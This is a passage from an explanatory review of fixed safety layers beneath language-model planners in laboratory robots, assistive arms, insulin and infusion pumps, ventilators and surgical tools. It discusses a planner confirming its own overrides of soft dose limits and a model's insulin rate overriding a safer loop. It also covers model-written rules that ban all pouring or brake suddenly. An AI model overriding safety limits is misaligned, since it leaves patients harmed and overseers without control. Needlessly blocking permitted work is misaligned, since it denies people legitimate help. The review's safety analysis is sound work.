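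The group trained the translator on 812 examples, made by rewording 203 original rules, and then tested it on rules from types of source left out of the training. In simulated laboratory tasks, unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of runs with the untrained translator, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, and in 23.8% with the full system. Both figures come from robots with a guard, so the comparison measures how much better translation improved the guard, not how much the guard improved safety. With a much simpler translator that searches for patterns in the text, the rate was 34.2%, so the full system's gain is smaller against this translator than against the untrained model.

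In these runs the guard also counted the hazards. Any hazard it could not recognise might have been left out of the count, so even 23.8% may be too low.

Two other tests did include a robot without a guard. In the first, the researchers replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe:

| Source of the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 7 | 1 |
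| Text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard's translator | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translations by people | 54 | 4 |

The guard clearly helps, but even with perfect translations (last row) it missed 16 unsafe scenarios, because nobody had written the kinds of checks they required, such as one for heat from chemical reactions. LabGuard also raised 7 false alarms in 30 safe scenarios, which would cause trouble in daily use.

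The second test used a poorly trained robot in a pouring task designed to provoke accidents. Compared with no guard, the full system raised the success rate from 10% to 40% of runs and cut average violations per run from 2.8 to 0.6. A simple filter on the arm's position, joints and speed achieved most of this improvement alone, with 30% success and 0.9 violations. The filter's limits are fixed numbers that do not come from the translated rules, so for this task, at least, a laboratory would have gained more from limiting the arm's motion than from translating its safety manual.

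Yang and colleagues did all of this in simulation and say that it does not establish safety in a real laboratory. The simulator keeps an exact record of every container's contents. In a real laboratory, somebody may rinse a beaker with bleach and put it back on the shelf while the robot's records still list it as empty. The acid rule would then allow the pour even if the translation were perfect. Barcodes would help with bottles from a supplier, but less with a beaker that people keep refilling.

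### Safe-SDL: a proposal without a test

*Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out a more ambitious design for a whole self-driving laboratory. It begins with a formal description of the conditions in which the laboratory may operate, such as permitted temperatures, pressures and combinations of chemicals. Control barrier functions then correct commands as the equipment runs. Between the two is a procedure borrowed from databases, in which an operation either finishes properly or does not count as done:

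1. The planner requests a change.
2. The software reserves the equipment, so that no other process can use it, and records its state.
3. A simulation predicts everything that would happen on the way to the new state.
4. A check compares the prediction with the limits.
5. The equipment carries out the change under continuous monitoring.
6. Sensors confirm the result, and the software releases the equipment.

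In the leading example, a planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would rise sharply to 300 °C, so the check rejects the request. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this passes the check.

Some arithmetic shows why slow addition can help. Suppose a reagent releases 60 kilojoules as it reacts in 200 grams of liquid, and each gram needs 2 joules to warm by one degree. If none of the heat escapes, the temperature rises by

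ΔT = Q / (m · c) = 60,000 / (200 × 2) = 150 °C

If the reaction finishes in one minute, it releases heat at 1,000 watts. If the same reaction is spread over 30 minutes, it averages 33 watts, which a cooling system rated at 100 watts can handle. This works only if each drop reacts soon after it arrives. If the reaction is slow to start, unreacted liquid builds up in the flask and can later release its heat all at once.

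A gate could quite easily enforce a limit on the rate of addition if the heat released by the reaction were known, but self-driving laboratories exist largely to try reactions that nobody has measured. *Safe-SDL* accepts that new reactions may need cautious assumptions until experiments provide better figures. Those assumptions would slow the laboratory most during its most original work.

*Safe-SDL* calls for "rollback" after a failure, much as a database undoes a failed transaction by restoring the old record, but software cannot separate two chemicals that have already reacted. At that point the laboratory can stop adding reagent, turn up the cooling and ventilate the room. The simulation and the check before the operation therefore matter much more than they would for a database.

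*Safe-SDL* contains no experiments with its own design. It relies partly on published benchmarks in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards, and it also points to existing laboratory software that uses similar ideas. The benchmark results are a good reason to want some protection beneath the planner, but they don't show that the paper's design works. The paper presents the catalyst example as a documented intervention, but gives no measurements, reactor details or name for the reaction. Its closing note defers deployment results to a later version.

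Even so, parts of the proposal need little further proof. Pressure vessels already have rupture disks, which burst at a set pressure and release the contents before the vessel fails. A disk works with the computer switched off and needs no prediction of the reaction. *Safe-SDL* keeps such devices as the last protection and also recommends limiting the total energy available, which a laboratory can often do by using less material. With a tenth of the reagent in the same amount of liquid, the reaction above could raise the temperature by only 15 °C, even if the planner added everything at once.

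The final confirmation step is harder to get right because it is limited by what the instrument can detect. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that produced a by-product with the same molecular mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system carried on to the next reaction with the wrong material. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

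### When a language model does the checking

Some laboratory systems use a language model to check plans, either instead of fixed rules or alongside them. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid-handling machine. Before anything reaches the machine, a language model checks the procedure in one of two ways. In guided checks, it looks for one known type of error at a time, such as the wrong arrangement of vials. In unguided checks, it reviews and corrects the whole procedure repeatedly, stopping when it finds nothing more to change or after five rounds.

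The group compared the resulting procedures with correct ones it had written by hand for five experiments. Guided checks mainly improved the choice of steps, and unguided checks mainly improved the amounts of chemicals. Versions with unguided checks had 37% to more than 50% less error in the amounts than the basic versions. Some of this gain probably came from the stronger model that did the unguided checking. The group used GPT-4o and o3-mini, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes with or without a check.

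The best version still had a typical error of about 3% of the range of correct amounts, or 15 microlitres if the correct amounts ran from 0 to 500 microlitres. An error of that size may be harmless in a calibration sample and serious for a reactive catalyst, but the score is the same in both cases. The tests measured whether the procedures were correct and did not assess their safety.

In one experiment that called for a 28% ammonia solution, the language model passed only the word "ammonia" to a calculation tool, which returned the wrong concentration. A fixed rule that refused any request without a percentage would have caught this mistake every time. A language model is more useful for catching errors that depend on what the chemist meant. In another experiment, weaker models treated a 1% solution as the pure chemical. A model that understands the request can notice this error, but a format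 check would miss it because every number was in a valid format.

In its last stage, AutoLabs uses rule-based code to convert the finished procedure into the machine's long instruction file, because Panapitiya and colleagues found that language models could not reliably write these files. This ensures that the file matches the procedure, but a mistake in the procedure, such as the wrong amount of ammonia, will also appear in the file.

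Chemist Eye uses a vision-language model to look for hazards in images of the laboratory, rather than in the protocol. This could fill some of the gaps in RABIT, which has no camera and does not account for people nearby. Rules about doors and temperatures would not detect a researcher lying on the floor, for example.

If such a monitor is as slow as the one in RoboAssist, it cannot prevent a sudden collision. It can also miss problems or raise false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. A laboratory could still use it safely by letting it stop the robot but never approve a command the fixed rules have blocked.

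## How is the idea used in devices that patients wear or that deliver drugs?

A laboratory robot can usually stop when a check fails, and the worst result is often a spoilt experiment. Stopping is less safe for a device that a patient wears or depends on. An exoskeleton that freezes may hold an arm in a painful position, an insulin pump that stops for long enough makes its user ill, and a ventilator has to keep running. Often, nobody nearby is trained to take over.

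### A voice-controlled arm with nine commands

*Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely* (Muntean, Leba and Ionica, 2026) describes a voice interface for people who can't easily move an arm. Of its nine commands, four move the shoulder, two move the elbow and one rotates the wrist. REST returns every joint to its starting position, and STOP freezes the arm. The researchers tested the interface only on a computer model of a human arm.

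A spoken sentence goes through these steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. Fixed substitutions repair known mishearings, such as "four arm" for "forearm" and "cheese" for "cease".
3. If the text contains a word from the STOP list, the arm freezes. If it contains one from the REST list, the arm returns to rest. In either case the remaining steps don't run.
4. Otherwise, a small neural network called DistilBERT picks one of the nine commands. It is a language classifier and cannot generate text, so the worst it can do is pick the wrong command.
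5. A gate checks that the command is on the list and that the network's confidence is at least 0.6, then that the joint has room to move, and finally that the motion is within a speed cap and isn't part of a rapid back-and-forth.

The gate has three layers, which check meaning, feasible movement and safety. The STOP and REST rule is part of the safety layer but runs before everything else. In an earlier version it did not run first, and "stop moving the shoulder up" raised the shoulder. That version made this kind of mistake on 25 of 218 phrases written to provoke it, and the new version made it on none. This mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly, since any phrase containing a listed word now stops the arm. "Don't stop" presumably stops it too, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous. Live speech triggered the STOP rule only five times.

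Fourteen native Romanian speakers, using English, produced 2,705 inputs. On average, about 77% of a speaker's inputs passed the gate the first time, with individual rates from 60% to 95%. The gate was right to block most of the inputs it rejected, because their text was a fragment such as "the forearm" or was unrelated to the arm. It wrongly rejected 38 (2.02%) of the 1,885 inputs whose text contained a clear movement command.

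The classifier made only one mistake in 1,847 inputs, but its answers were graded against a hand-written rule that looked for a body part and a direction in the same text. That rule could have done nearly all of the classifier's work, so the trial doesn't show that the network was needed. The network also chose a movement for 99 inputs with a missing or conflicting direction, such as "move the forearm", and the gate apparently let them through. Requiring one clear direction would have blocked them. Muntean and colleagues report a 17-fold improvement over a simpler system, but that system accepted only seven exact phrases.

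### When the device mishears "stop"

The gate receives only text, so it cannot recover a command that the speech recogniser has lost. If a user says "stop" and the recogniser writes "top", the gate can refuse the input or ask again, but the text does not show which word the user said. If the recogniser turns "raise the elbow" into "lower the elbow", the gate receives a valid command and passes it. Neither the 2.02% nor the single classifier error includes such cases, because the researchers judged each input by its transcript and had no recordings to check it against.

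The substitutions help because they run before the gate and because "four arm" has no other likely meaning here. They correct only errors that someone has noticed, in this case among Romanian speakers. Wrongly changing "cheese" to "cease" causes a needless pause at worst, but a substitution that wrongly creates a movement command could move an arm when nobody asked for it.

Rejecting a movement command leaves the arm where it is, which is usually safe. Rejecting "stop" can leave it doing the very thing the user wants to end. If "stop" fared no better than other inputs, and each attempt were independent, the chance of failing twice in a row would be

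(1 − 0.77)² ≈ 5%

For the speaker with the lowest pass rate, it would be about 16%. The true figures could be worse, because someone who is frightened or in pain may well be misheard again.

The simulated arm limits harm by moving in steps. The command "shoulder up" raises the joint by 20 degrees over about half a second, and then the arm waits. An exoskeleton that moves continuously would need another protection, such as a switch that the user holds to keep the arm moving and releases to stop it without speaking. The right switch depends on what the user can still move, and nobody with an arm impairment took part in these trials.

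The interface also treats STOP and REST as near equivalents, though STOP freezes the arm and REST returns it to its starting position. In a written test of the classifier alone, it labelled 40 of 200 STOP phrases as REST. The word lists catch the obvious phrasings first, but with other phrasings, the arm could move when the user wants it to freeze. If the arm has caught on clothing or is pressing against a wheelchair, that movement might cause the injury the user was trying to prevent.

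### A language model above a fuzzy controller

*Toward Shape Memory Alloy Actuation in Exoskeletons* (Kopowski, Osińska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language model for an exoskeleton driven by either ordinary servo motors or wires that contract when heated. The model may turn a request into target positions, but it may not set a current, voltage, temperature or torque, or take part in the fast control loop. Before anything moves, a deterministic check would test the model's output against limits on range, speed, acceleration, torque, duration and temperature.

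Fixed code then works out how to reach the target. One version moves in equal steps. The other uses fuzzy rules, which apply by degrees. Each rule has a constant output, zᵢ, and a weight, wᵢ, for how well it fits the present situation, and the result is the weighted average:

output = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose one rule sets a step of 1 degree when the joint is near its target and another sets 5 degrees when it is far away. If the joint counts as 25% near and 75% far, the step is 4 degrees. The motion therefore slows smoothly as the joint approaches its target, and the method is still deterministic.

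The group actually built a robotic hand with five servo motors and no heated wires. The hand had no external position sensor, so the fuzzy code could shape the commanded motion but could not correct the real motion.

The language model ran on a local computer and gave exactly the right targets for 25 of 27 supported commands, but it rejected only 17 of the 33 commands it should have refused. A check on range or speed might not stop the other 16, because a model that misunderstands an unsupported request can still produce angles the hand can reach. The gate would need a list of supported movements as well as limits on each one.

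The model took 25 seconds to respond on average, and one in twenty responses took longer than about 67 seconds. Kopowski and colleagues conclude that the model suits only the supervisory layer. Even in that layer, 25 seconds is a long wait when someone needs to let go of an object quickly, such as a hot cup.

### Hard and soft limits in infusion pumps

Drug delivery devices had fixed limits of this kind well before language models. A hospital infusion pump often stores a library of drugs with a normal dose range for each. If a nurse enters a dose outside a soft limit, the pump gives a warning, and the nurse can confirm the dose and continue. If the dose is outside a hard limit, the pump will not start.

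Suppose a drug has a soft limit of 10 millilitres an hour and a hard limit of 30. If a nurse means to enter 5 but types 50, the pump will not start. If she types 15, it shows a warning. If she types 9, it shows no warning, even though the patient will receive nearly twice the intended dose. The pump also applies the correct limits only if she has selected the right drug.

Soft limits let nurses override a warning because some patients need unusual doses, but this also lets them override warnings about real mistakes. If only 2 warnings in 100 reflect a real mistake, a nurse who overrides every one is right 98 times, so overriding easily becomes a habit, as it did for the Therac-25 operator at Tyler.

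A language-model planner makes this worse if it can confirm its own overrides, because the soft limit then does little more than log them. A person should confirm any override, and the hard limit should apply no matter who or what requests the dose.

No clear example has emerged of a language model directing a hospital infusion pump. The closest work is automated anaesthesia, which adjusts infusions based on monitored signals. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025) reports that most of this research uses controllers that learn by trial and error, each managing one drug.

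### Limits on a dose that nobody can take back

An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* states that these systems usually aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and that regulators need safety logic they can audit. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness within hours, while the harm from too little develops fairly slowly. The pump cannot remove insulin once it is under the skin.

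The program therefore keeps track of insulin on board, the part of earlier doses that has yet to act. A standard calculator for the dose at a meal works like this:

dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio + correction

correction = (glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin on board, but no less than zero when glucose is above target

Suppose someone is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. Her glucose is 220 mg/dL, her target is 120, and each unit lowers her glucose by 50. She needs 6 units for the meal and 2 to correct the high reading, but 1.5 units from an earlier dose are still active, so the correction falls to 0.5 and the total dose is 6.5. A calculator that ignored the earlier insulin would give 8 units and could lower her glucose to 45, which is dangerously low.

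Insulin on board, which is insulin already delivered that has not yet acted, plays much the same role as speed in the Simplex calculation for a tool near tissue. A glucose of 110 mg/dL may be unsafe if that insulin will lower it too far, just as a tool a few millimetres from tissue may be unsafe if it is moving too fast to stop in time.

Low-glucose suspension is an insulin pump's closest equivalent to a brake. The pump stops delivering insulin when glucose falls below a threshold, or when the program predicts that it soon will. If glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 65 in half an hour, so a predictive system would suspend delivery now. Insulin already delivered keeps acting, so the person may still need to eat sugar. The pump also has to resume delivery, because a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long.

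Conventional controllers built with such limits already work well in people. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports a pilot trial in which an established controller kept glucose in range 87.5% of the time, while glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.8% of the time. A neural network did about as well with a sixth of the computation.

Language models don't reliably account for insulin on board, the insulin still active from earlier doses, by themselves. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from caregivers about high glucose in children with type 1 diabetes. Four models accessed through a programming interface and two used as chatbots all sometimes advised insulin without a clear warning about earlier doses. A pump can subtract insulin on board with simple arithmetic,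 and no planner should be able to skip that step.

### Language models that choose insulin doses

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) applies this principle to insulin dosing. Two small language models learned to imitate a controller trained by trial and error, and to explain each dose in words. The model cannot send commands to the pump. A fixed layer reduces any dose that would raise the insulin still active in the body above the patient's limit. It also blocks every extra dose while glucose is below about 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, because at that rate it would reach 70 mg/dL within 15 minutes. If the dose contradicts the explanation, the system returns to a low preset rate and calls for help.

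In simulation, the better model kept adults' glucose in range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the controller it had imitated and 69.8% for ordinary insulin therapy. Its failure rate, which counts glucose below 40 or above 600, was still 1.6%, against 0.35% for ordinary therapy. For adolescents, the failure rates were about 1.5% with the model and zero with ordinary therapy. Ordinary therapy had advance notice of meals, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the fixed layer prevents catastrophic errors.

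The language model failed less often than the controller it had copied, and Sarkar suggests that putting doses into words smoothed out extreme ones. The fixed layer is at least as likely an explanation, but Sarkar reports no figures for how often it intervened. Sarkar also describes the data in the results table as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", so it is unclear how much came from new simulation runs.

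*DiabAgent* is a larger and more informative test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DiabAgent*, had language models manage simulated patients for three days at a time, using simulated pumps that reject doses too large, too frequent or otherwise outside the device's limits. The score runs from 0 to 100:

score = 0.50 · time in range + 0.35 · avoidance of lows + 0.15 · steadiness

The glucose range here is about 72 to 144 mg/dL, which is tighter than usual. Over 212 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 with one scheduled decision an hour, and OpenAPS, an open-source conventional controller, scored 71.2 with one every 15 minutes. Four other language models scored below OpenAPS. OpenAPS might have matched Claude's score if it had made decisions more often, since its score rose from 63.2 to 71.2 when the interval between decisions fell from an hour to 15 minutes.

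In three further cases, the group combined the two. The conventional loop adjusted the pump as new sensor readings arrived, and the language model made slower decisions above it.

| Case | Loop alone | Language model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping slow meals | 71.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| Stress wearing off | 79.1 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| Eating again after illness | 67.7 | 74.7 | 74.5 |

The combination did best in two cases and about as well as the language model alone in the third. Each figure comes from a single run, and glucose never fell below 70, so the figures can't be used to judge whether the loop makes a language model safer.

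The loop can't really do so, because when the language model sets a temporary rate, that rate overrides the loop until it expires or the model cancels it. This is Brooks's order of priority, in which the higher layer overrides the lower one. The simulated pump in these cases accepts temporary rates of up to 30 units an hour, a limit that suits the machine rather than the patient. Half an hour at that rate would give the person in the meal example more than twice her dose for a full meal. A safer rule would let the loop cut the model's rate at any time but never raise it.

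Limits on single doses can also fail to address the actual fault. One simulated girl had a leak where the tube entered her skin, so only 15% of her insulin got through. The model replaced the tubing once, and delivery recovered. When the leak returned twice, the model attributed the problem to food or changing needs and kept adding insulin. It requested 60 doses in three days, and the pump refused only one, because it came too soon after the last. Her glucose was in range 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS. A fixed rule that required a tubing change after several doses without effect would probably have worked better than either a dose limit or the model's judgement.

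In another case, the model detected low glucose that a fixed rule would have missed. A faulty sensor read about 94 when the child's glucose was 50, so a pump set to suspend at 70 would have kept delivering insulin. The model prompted a finger-prick test, gave sugar, and checked again when the same pattern returned the next day. Glucose was below 70 for 3.5% of the time, compared with 11% under OpenAPS.

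Timely information helped the model far more than frequent decisions. In a separate leak test with hourly decisions, adding meal reports and written descriptions of events raised its score from 55 to 98. Without them, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added only about 10 points. This fits the usual design, which pairs a slow planner with a fast control loop.

### A ventilator with a language model as its checker

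*VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied language models to ventilation for acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which damaged lungs take up too little oxygen. Several agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, proposed and debated six settings, including the volume of each breath and the concentration of oxygen. They made a new decision every 30 minutes for a simulated day. Another language-model agent audited their reasoning and could either replace it or have them redo it. For the most severely ill patients, it corrected 11.5% of plans.

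The system did better than simpler ways of prompting the same model. In severe cases, blood acidity reached a dangerous level at a rate of 8%, compared with 37% for a model given only a few examples. Breath volume broke its safety limit at a rate of 1.2%, compared with 19%.

The 1.2% rate is small but avoidable. In this type of ventilation the machine sets the breath volume directly, so one line of code could cap the volume at the limit and reduce the rate to zero. The language models' reasoning is more useful for blood acidity, which no rule can set directly because it depends on how the patient responds.

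Hao and colleagues intend the system to advise clinicians, and say that any real use would need hardware limits, such as pressure valves, that override the software. A valve can limit pressure but can't deliver breaths, so if the planner fails or the gate rejects its settings, the ventilator has to sound an alarm and continue with settings that a clinician has already approved.

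## What can such a layer not catch?

A layer beneath a planner can only compare measured or stored values with conditions that somebody chose in advance, so it misses errors that those conditions don't cover. For example, a pressure valve on a ventilator limits every breath, but it cannot detect that someone has entered another patient's settings. Some of these failures have good remedies, but for others the best remedy so far is a person who is paying attention.

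### Permitted but wrong

A control layer can miss a well-executed action on the wrong target. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct. The two ducts lie close together and can look alike. If a planner calls a "clip" skill on the wrong one, the tool can approach slowly, keep its pivot at the incision, stay under the force limit and close its jaws completely. Every check passes, and the patient still has a serious injury. Similarly, a laboratory arm can draw exactly the right volume from sample 18 instead of sample 81.

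Barcodes can prevent many mix-ups of samples and patients, but a duct can't carry one. The surgeon could instead mark the right duct on the camera image, and the software could block any clip more than a few millimetres from the mark. This would catch the error if the planner chose the wrong duct, but not if the surgeon marked the wrong one. The mark would also have to follow the tissue as it moves.

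Direct evidence on such mistakes is scarce, and the closest comes from a simulation with coloured blocks. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a neural network as a safety filter that takes its rule in words, such as "grasp the red cube". The robot's controller always reached for the nearest block, and the researchers always put a wrong block nearest, so without the filter the robot never grasped the blocks in the right order. Working from camera images, the filter kept every grasp correct in 80% of trials with three blocks and 64% with four, which is far too unreliable for bile duct surgery.

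In another test, the instruction named a cube when the correct object was a cylinder. The robot still grasped the correct object in 64% of trials, apparently by relying on colour. Tabbara and colleagues note that whether the filter should have refused depends on what the user meant. A surgical system should refuse, because a mismatch between the instruction and the anatomy may mean the planner has misidentified the anatomy.

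Steps that are each acceptable can also add up to harm. Ramnauth and colleagues describe conversations that gradually go wrong even though each reply is acceptable. A surgical equivalent might be a retractor that stays within its force limit but holds an organ aside for so long that the tissue loses its blood supply. A time limit would help, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

### When the sensor is wrong

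A filter controls the measured distance, which may differ from the real one. In the earlier tissue example, the filter was set to stop the tool 1 mm short and worked as designed, but the sensor overstated the distance by 1.5 mm, so the tool went half a millimetre into the tissue.

If engineers can show that the error never exceeds some bound, ε, the filter can subtract that bound from every reading. With a gain of 2 per second, the speed limit becomes

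v ≤ 2(reading − 1 − ε)

| Largest error, ε | Reading when the tool stops | True distance when it stops | Speed limit at a reading of 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 8 mm/s |
| 0.5 mm | 1.5 mm | 1 to 2 mm | 7 mm/s |
| 1.5 mm | 2.5 mm | 1 to 4 mm | 5 mm/s |
| 3 mm | 4 mm | 1 to 7 mm | 2 mm/s |

The filter now keeps the tool at least 1 mm away by adding the sensor's error bound to the margin, but the sensor may just as easily understate the distance. With an error bound of 1.5 mm, the tool could then stop 4 mm away, which may be too far to do its job. Between two vessels 6 mm apart, 1 mm margins leave a fine tip 4 mm of room. Adding 1.5 mm on each side leaves only 1 mm, and adding 2 mm leaves none.

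Control theorists have applied this reasoning to whole machines. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) requires a command that is safe for every true state consistent with the estimate. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the approach on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

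*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) offers a more graduated guarantee, in which the machine stays in its original safe set if the error in its state estimate is small and in an enlarged set if the error is larger. For a surgical tool, the enlarged set might allow up to 0.3 mm of travel into the tissue, which could be tolerable in muscle but not in the wall of an artery. Stronger settings protect against larger errors, but settings that are too strong make the command swing sharply in response to tiny changes in the estimate, which would also be hazardous near tissue.

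All these methods need a bound on the error, and nobody can give a useful one for a vessel hidden behind blood or smoke. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot cannot avoid hazards its sensors cannot perceive, such as spoiled milk if it has no sense of smell. The best remedy is to add a second sensor that fails in different circumstances. A force sensor would still work when blood covers the lens, but it would detect an object only after the tool had touched it.

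### Hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can move slowly and keep clear of every object, yet still ruin a laptop by spilling water from an open cup it carries overhead. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses a language model to identify such hazards from a labelled three-dimensional map, and a barrier function filter to keep the cup out of the space above the laptop. In a laboratory, the same method could keep an open flask of solvent away from a hotplate. The filter can enforce a region once the model has supplied it, but it does not protect against a hazard that the model overlooks.

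Some hazards can't be defined as a region to avoid. Sinha and colleagues give the example of switching off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. Other hazards are delayed, and a blanket left on a space heater may cause no harm for some time. Even documented hazards can be hard to turn into checks, as the unsafe events that remained with LabGuard suggest.

Tabbara and colleagues' filter skips the translation into regions and works from the words and camera images. It learns to estimate

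V(s) = max over π of min over t of h(sₜ)

where h is the safety margin, π is a way of acting and t is a future time. V is therefore the smallest margin the robot would meet if it acted as safely as possible from state s. If V is negative, nothing the robot does can prevent a failure. The filter makes a similar estimate for each proposed action and passes the action if the result is above a small threshold. Otherwise, it samples several alternatives and picks the one closest to the original that passes.

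The researchers tested it in 50 simulated scenes per task, with instructions such as "avoid the milk box". They also ran a version that received the objects' exact positions.

| Task | Filter's information | Runs with a collision: no filter → filter | Task success: no filter → filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Exact positions | 76% → 46% | 100% → 60% |
| Moving a block | Cameras | 76% → 46% | 100% → 40% |
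| Wiping up dirt | Exact positions | 84% → 48% | 62% → 9% |
| Wiping up dirt | Cameras | 84% → 72% | 62% → 6% |

The filter did respond to its instructions. In a separate block-moving test, the robot touched the object it was supposed to avoid in 26% of trials and one the instructions did not mention in 74%. But in the wiping task with cameras, the filter prevented only 6 of 42 collisions, which could be due to chance, and the robot cleaned almost nothing. Better cameras would not be enough, since nearly half the runs had a collision even with exact positions. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter provides no guarantees.

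The same study also tested whether eleven vision-language models could detect violations in single images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures. Two models classified every image as safe. Newer models may do better, but a monitor that misses nearly half of the failures can't be the final safeguard.

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its information from inside the vision-language-action model. Such a model contains many attention heads, which weigh which parts of an image matter for the next output. In the model π0.5, one head reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to reach for. The filter reads this head in 0.8 milliseconds, treats every other object as an obstacle and tracks them all 20 times a second.

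In simulation with stationary obstacles, between 6.5% and 45.5% of runs still had a collision, depending on the tasks. The method helped most when the obstacle moved, with collision rates of 14% to 34%, compared with 50% to 90.5% for a filter that located the obstacle only at the start. Park and colleagues describe their barrier function as a practical margin, not a formal proof of safety. The filter protects only the gripper and does not check commands to open or close it, so it would not stop the robot from dropping a flask.

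### Is a learned filter still deterministic?

A trained network can be deterministic. Tabbara and colleagues' filter, as described, is not deterministic because it draws its alternatives at random, although engineers could make it so by fixing the random sequence. Park and colleagues' filter probably is deterministic, since it solves an optimisation problem using numbers the network has already computed, but it still had many collisions.

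Defenders of a fixed layer therefore need to be able to work out what it will do in an untested situation, as well as know that it is repeatable. An engineer can do that for a rule like "stop at a reading of 1 mm". For a network, an image with slightly different lighting is a new input, and only a trial will show how the network responds.

The arrangement in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* keeps more of the original argument because a fixed filter still enforces the boundaries. The arrangement is soundest when the learned part, like the vial robot's planner, can only tighten limits.

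Park and colleagues' attention head removes an object from the list of obstacles. Some part of the system has to do this, or the gripper could never touch anything. But if the network is steering the gripper toward the wrong vessel, the head will probably select that vessel, and the filter will stop protecting it. A planner that calls skills has an advantage here because it names its target, so a gate can check the target before the filter exempts it.

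### Missing and faulty rules

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing an agent's safety rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping or asking the user. One rule stops a household robot before it pours liquid onto anything except listed items that may get wet, such as houseplants. That rule covers 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks in the test set. With a full set of hand-written rules, the simulated robot completed none of the hazardous tasks, while its success on safe ones fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

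The researchers then had OpenAI's o1, a model that is now well out of date, write rules from ten safety guidelines and 25 example tasks. They report that these rules caught 95.56% of the risky cases. However, they also call that figure the precision, and give the recall as 70.96%:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = dangerous tasks caught / all dangerous tasks

If the recall is 70.96%, the rules miss 29 of every 100 dangerous tasks and raise about 3 false alarms. If the precision and recall labels are swapped, the rules miss only 4 but raise about 39 false alarms. The labels may be swapped, because Wang and colleagues say they used safe tasks to calculate the 70.96%, and recall is calculated from dangerous tasks alone. The difference matters to a designer because the rules are too loose in the first case and too strict in the second.

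One rule about misplacing lit candles did not check whether the robot was picking up a lit candle. Another failed to flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. A third banned all pouring, even to water a plant. A surgical rule against bringing anything sharp near the patient would be useless for the same reason as the pouring ban, because it would also block necessary incisions.

Rules can improve if somebody records their mistakes. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, describe software that revises existing rules as follows:

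1. People label recorded runs as safe or unsafe.
2. The software finds the runs that the current rules misjudge.
3. A logic-learning program looks for conditions that separate the missed dangers from the false alarms.
4. The software tries small edits, such as adding a condition, an exception or a new rule.
5. It keeps the edit that scores best on the labelled runs, and repeats the process until nothing improves or it reaches a set limit.

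For the ban on pouring, a false alarm over a houseplant could lead to an exception for plants.

Ma and colleagues started with expert rules written in AgentSpec's language. In 100 runs of household tasks, these rules missed 35 of the 52 unsafe runs. AgentSpec's own tests on the same benchmark had no misses, but Ma and colleagues labelled their runs by their own criteria, such as whether the robot approached a danger zone without precautions. A perfect score may therefore mean only that the rules and the test cover the same hazards.

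After revision, the rules missed 3 unsafe runs and raised 4 false alarms. These counts cover every unsafe run in the data, so they apparently include runs that were used to develop the rules. A separate test on tasks not used to develop the rules is a better guide. In that test, the rules missed about one in nine unsafe runs, and one in five alarms was false.

The method can only combine conditions that programmers have supplied. If the software cannot detect what is in the kettle, no edit will fix the rule about heating it. The method also learns from mistakes, so a hospital would need to collect them from simulations and near misses rather than from injuries to patients. A person should approve every new exception, because an exception loosens a rule.

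### When stopping is dangerous

If a check fails while a robot's gripper is holding a bleeding vessel closed, a safe state of "open the jaws and retract" makes the patient bleed again. If the safe state is "cut the power", the result depends on whether the jaws stay shut without power. Wang and colleagues' driving tests include a simpler case, in which a car breaks the law by stopping in the fast lane behind an obstacle. One rule that o1 wrote for the same tests made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres.

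The safe state therefore has to depend on what the robot is doing when the check fails. Surgeons would have to choose the responses for each operation, but a plausible set might be:

| Phase | Response to a failed check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the camera | Stop and hold | Nothing depends on finishing the movement |
| Approaching with an empty tool | Stop, then back out along the same path if necessary | The path was clear a moment ago |
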